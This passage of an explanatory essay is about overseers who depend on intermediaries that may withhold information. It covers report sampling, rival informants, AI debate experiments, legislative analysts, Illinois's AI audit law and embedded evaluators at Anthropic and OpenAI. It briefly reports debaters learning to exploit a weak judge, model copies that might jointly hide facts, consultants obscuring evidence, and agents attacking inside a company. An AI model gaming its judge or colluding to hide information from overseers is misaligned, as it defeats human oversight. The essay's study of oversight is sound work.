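For a sample of 300 this comes to 39 per cent, so the board finds at least one serious report 61 per cent of the time. The table gives the chance of finding at least one for other sample sizes and for piles that contain fewer serious reports.

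| Reports read at random | 30 serious | 5 serious | 1 serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14% | 3% | under 1% |
| 300 | 61% | 14% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 42% | 10% |

A random sample can easily miss rare but important reports, because a report's importance doesn't affect its chance of being drawn. A report of a fault that could kill 200 people is no more likely to be drawn than a report of a broken seat. If there is only one such report, the chance of finding it equals the share of the pile that the board reads. If there are five, the board would have to read about 4,400 reports to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

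Sampling works much better when a distortion affects many reports. If a tenth of the withheld reports mention exhausted crews and the staff has passed on none of them, a sample of 50 will usually contain about five, and will miss them all only one time in 200. But a clean sample is weaker evidence than it looks, because even if the pile held 90 serious reports, a sample of 300 would miss them all about 6 per cent of the time.

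Reading 300 extra reports would also take the members a year and a half at their usual pace. More realistically, they could fill 50 of their 200 places with randomly drawn reports. If the staff held back 30 serious reports every year, the board would have a 14 per cent chance of finding at least one in any year and a 54 per cent chance over five years. Staff who expected the draws might behave better from the start, but the draws would be unlikely to uncover a single report buried once.

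The board is more likely to find a serious report if it knows where to look. Suppose 1,000 reports mention brakes, and four of the five serious reports are among them. If the board reads 500 of those 1,000 at random, it has a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one serious report. But it then relies on whoever sorted the reports, who may have missed a mechanic's note about a "spongy pedal". An AI system could do the sorting, and the board could sample the reports it rejected. A better system would reject fewer serious reports, so a small sample would be less likely to include one.

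All these figures assume that someone other than the staff holds the complete list and draws the sample, and that the members recognise a serious report when they read it. A sample cannot reveal an incident that nobody recorded or correct a falsified record.

### Rival informants

Someone who knows what the staff left out can tell the overseer. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts examined when competition between informants brings out the truth. Their informants, like the operators with graded safety certificates, can withhold facts but not falsify them. Assuming the worst about silence works only if the listener knows what the informant wants and what information he has. Milgrom and Roberts showed that competition can protect even a listener who believes whatever she is shown.

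Suppose the board would order six brake inspections a year if it had all the facts. The operator wants as few as possible, and a trade union wants as many as possible. If the operator's evidence alone would lead the board to order three, the union gains by producing the evidence the operator left out. If the union's evidence alone would lead the board to order nine, the operator gains by doing the same. Whenever the board would order a number other than six, one side has a reason to reveal more. This doesn't require either side to be honest or the board members to be clever.

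This works only if, for any mistake the board might be about to make, some informant would prefer the right decision and can prove the facts that support it. Suppose the real problem is that crews are drinking on duty. The operator fears a fine and the union fears dismissals, so neither mentions the drinking. They may argue about everything else, which could lead the board to believe it has heard the whole story.

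The union also has to know the facts. If only the operator holds the maintenance logs, the union cannot reveal what is in them. Rivals also need money to keep taking part. In Wagner's account of flooded agencies, the poorer side runs out of it.

### Debate between AI models

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed setting AI systems against each other in the same way. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. The researchers hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose.

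In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues tested whether debate helps a judge who cannot read the source. Two models that had read a long story argued for opposing answers to a question about it, one right and one wrong. The judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted, which software had checked against the text. Human judges chose correctly 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they had neither the story nor the debate. For AI judges weaker than the debaters, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which suggests that the debater arguing for the right answer had an advantage.

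An overseer who reads an AI summary usually hears from only one model. Researchers simulate this with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. When Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) used human debaters and consultants, judges were right 84 per cent of the time with two debaters and 74 per cent with one consultant. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the errors in those consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence; an opposing debater would have had a reason to quote it.

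Later results are less encouraging. In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games, and measured the gap between them in Elo, the rating system used in chess. A 400-point gap in chess means that the stronger player should score about ten points out of eleven. At that gap, the overseer succeeded about 52 per cent of the time in debate and less than 14 per cent in the other three games. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that success in all four games fell further as the overseen system grew stronger.

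*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) asked people about ten scientific and technical developments that few outsiders know, such as "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Each judge chose between two statements, read a short debate and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while a single consultant made no significant difference. When groups of judges cast weighted votes, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

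These are real gains, but the individual judges were still wrong more than four times in ten. Khan's judges did far better, perhaps because the debaters could quote from a text and software checked their quotations. The questions also differed, so the comparison is only rough. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise in accuracy there, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, was not statistically significant.

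Debate helped AI judges less consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0, though that drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Adding more AI judges did not help significantly. In panels of similar models, a judge who was the only one to be right gave way to the others more often than a judge who was the only one to be wrong, even though the judges who were right had been more confident. In mixed panels the pattern reversed. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

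Both debaters in Carro's experiment were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Instructing two copies to argue opposite sides can create the conflict of interest that Milgrom and Roberts require, but it cannot give them different knowledge. If one copy overlooks a report because of its wording, the other will probably miss it too, even when arguing the opposite side, as with repeated readings by a single model. If both copies wanted to hide the same thing, they would have no conflict of interest over it, like the operator and the union with the drunken crews.

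Debate experiments also give the judge a question and two possible answers, but an overseer worried about omissions often doesn't know what to ask. She could instead ask the second model to search the full record for anything important that the summary left out. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites earlier findings that such critiques help people spot flaws in summaries and code, although the critic sometimes invents problems. The overseer can check these against the record, which takes time, but nothing prompts her to look for a point that both models missed.

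### Analysts of one's own

A legislature can also employ its own analysts to produce estimates. The US Congress created the Congressional Budget Office in 1974, during a fight with President Nixon over spending. At the time, Congress had to rely largely on the president's budget staff for estimates. Twenty years later, the office concluded that President Clinton's health plan would add about $70 billion to the deficit over six years, whereas the administration had promised to cut the deficit by nearly $60 billion. Clinton's party controlled Congress at the time, so the office was not simply serving the majority. The plan failed, though it also faced much other opposition.

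Alexander Hertel-Fernandez (2014) studied model bills circulated in the American states by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a network of businesses and conservative legislators. Legislators with few staff and little time were more likely to copy them. This fits the idea that people who cannot draft or research a bill rely on whoever offers one. But states that pay for large legislative staffs differ from other states in many ways, and statistical controls may not account for all of them.

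Analysts are intermediaries too, and members may be no better able to check their work than the regular staff's, but they do gain a second account to compare with the first. The Budget Office still gets much of its data from the agencies whose plans it assesses. A legislature can also abolish its analysts, as Congress did in 1995 when it closed its Office of Technology Assessment to save money. Members seldom notice what they have lost, because they don't know what the analysts would have told them.

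Some members can read the original papers instead. At the Supreme Court, a single office outside the clerks' pool can get a petition heard even if the shared memo understated its merits, provided enough justices agree. Justice Stevens's clerks went through the petitions themselves and picked out those that deserved his attention. He still relied on clerks, but not on the one who wrote the shared memo. Wallander's comparison of his votes with those of justices in the pool does not show how many petitions were heard because of this separate review. The safety board could similarly have one member in nine work only from original reports, though that member would still need to choose which ones to read.

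### Illinois's right of audit

None of these checks works if the overseen party can withhold its records. Illinois has gone furthest among American states towards giving outsiders a right to see AI developers' records. Its new law, SB 315, requires independent audits, unlike the laws of California and New York (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers of the most advanced models must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later.

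The auditor must receive all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must keep each unredacted audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards (DLA Piper, 2026), so a later investigator could compare the full report with what the public saw.

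These terms are stronger than those Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had at OpenAI, since a developer could not lawfully withhold a necessary document just because it preferred to. The two sides may still argue over what is necessary, and the developer chooses the auditor. The audit covers compliance with the act and the controls meant to ensure it, so a developer could pass even if its agents did something the act did not require it to prevent. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill under which the government would license and oversee the auditors, which would limit a developer's freedom to pick a lenient one.

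An annual audit also goes out of date quickly when companies replace their models several times a year. Caputo proposes that government agencies record each version of their AI systems and start a new procedure when an update effectively changes the rule a system applies. An auditor of AI developers could use a similar record to tell whether last year's findings still apply.

The Illinois law gives employees a way to report concerns, such as a dangerous transcript, that an auditor might not know to ask about or might find only by chance. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who raised the concern and summarise the reports for their directors every quarter. Employees may also use a hotline run by the state's attorney general.

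### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators wanted this. Outsiders had mostly tested models shortly before release, which was too late to catch the attack on Hugging Face, since that happened much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, hoped to take part, so it had an interest in making this argument. The argument still seems right, because testing a finished model reveals little about what agents have already done inside the company.

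Anthropic has come closest to the promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can look around without asking for each file, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover.

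Anthropic's other evaluators have less independence. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish. Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, will test models and assess whether they behave as intended. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for this work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company they have other significant business with.

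OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR's assignment shows how much an assessor's findings depend on who defines the material it can sample. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that let METR set its own priorities and sample saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and monitoring records, all from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success.) METR can therefore draw its own sample, as the safety board needs to do, but it cannot find misconduct in any other run. Choosing the largest run is at least a simple rule, and harder to manipulate than a selection made by hand. OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look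 independent at all* (2026).

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has less freedom. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, have six weeks from early December to review selected tests of whether models deceive or manipulate people. They may ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that their access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its complete findings. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

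Apollo planned to send six people for four months. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that they may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

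Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. An evaluator who cannot rely on employees to volunteer information has to guess what to request.

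The White House accord of 29 September adds little to this. It calls for companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC, but it is voluntary, so the auditor has no right under it to see anything a company declines to show. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports OpenAI's claim that its four assessments support its commitments under the accord, so the company has been able to decide for itself what counts as an adequate assessment.

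Apollo and Transluce secured the right to describe what OpenAI withheld, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Transluce will list what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Readers can then take a refusal as a sign that the withheld information is unfavourable, although Jin, Luca and Martin's experiment suggests that many will not be sceptical enough.

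Apollo was using this right by early December. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion.
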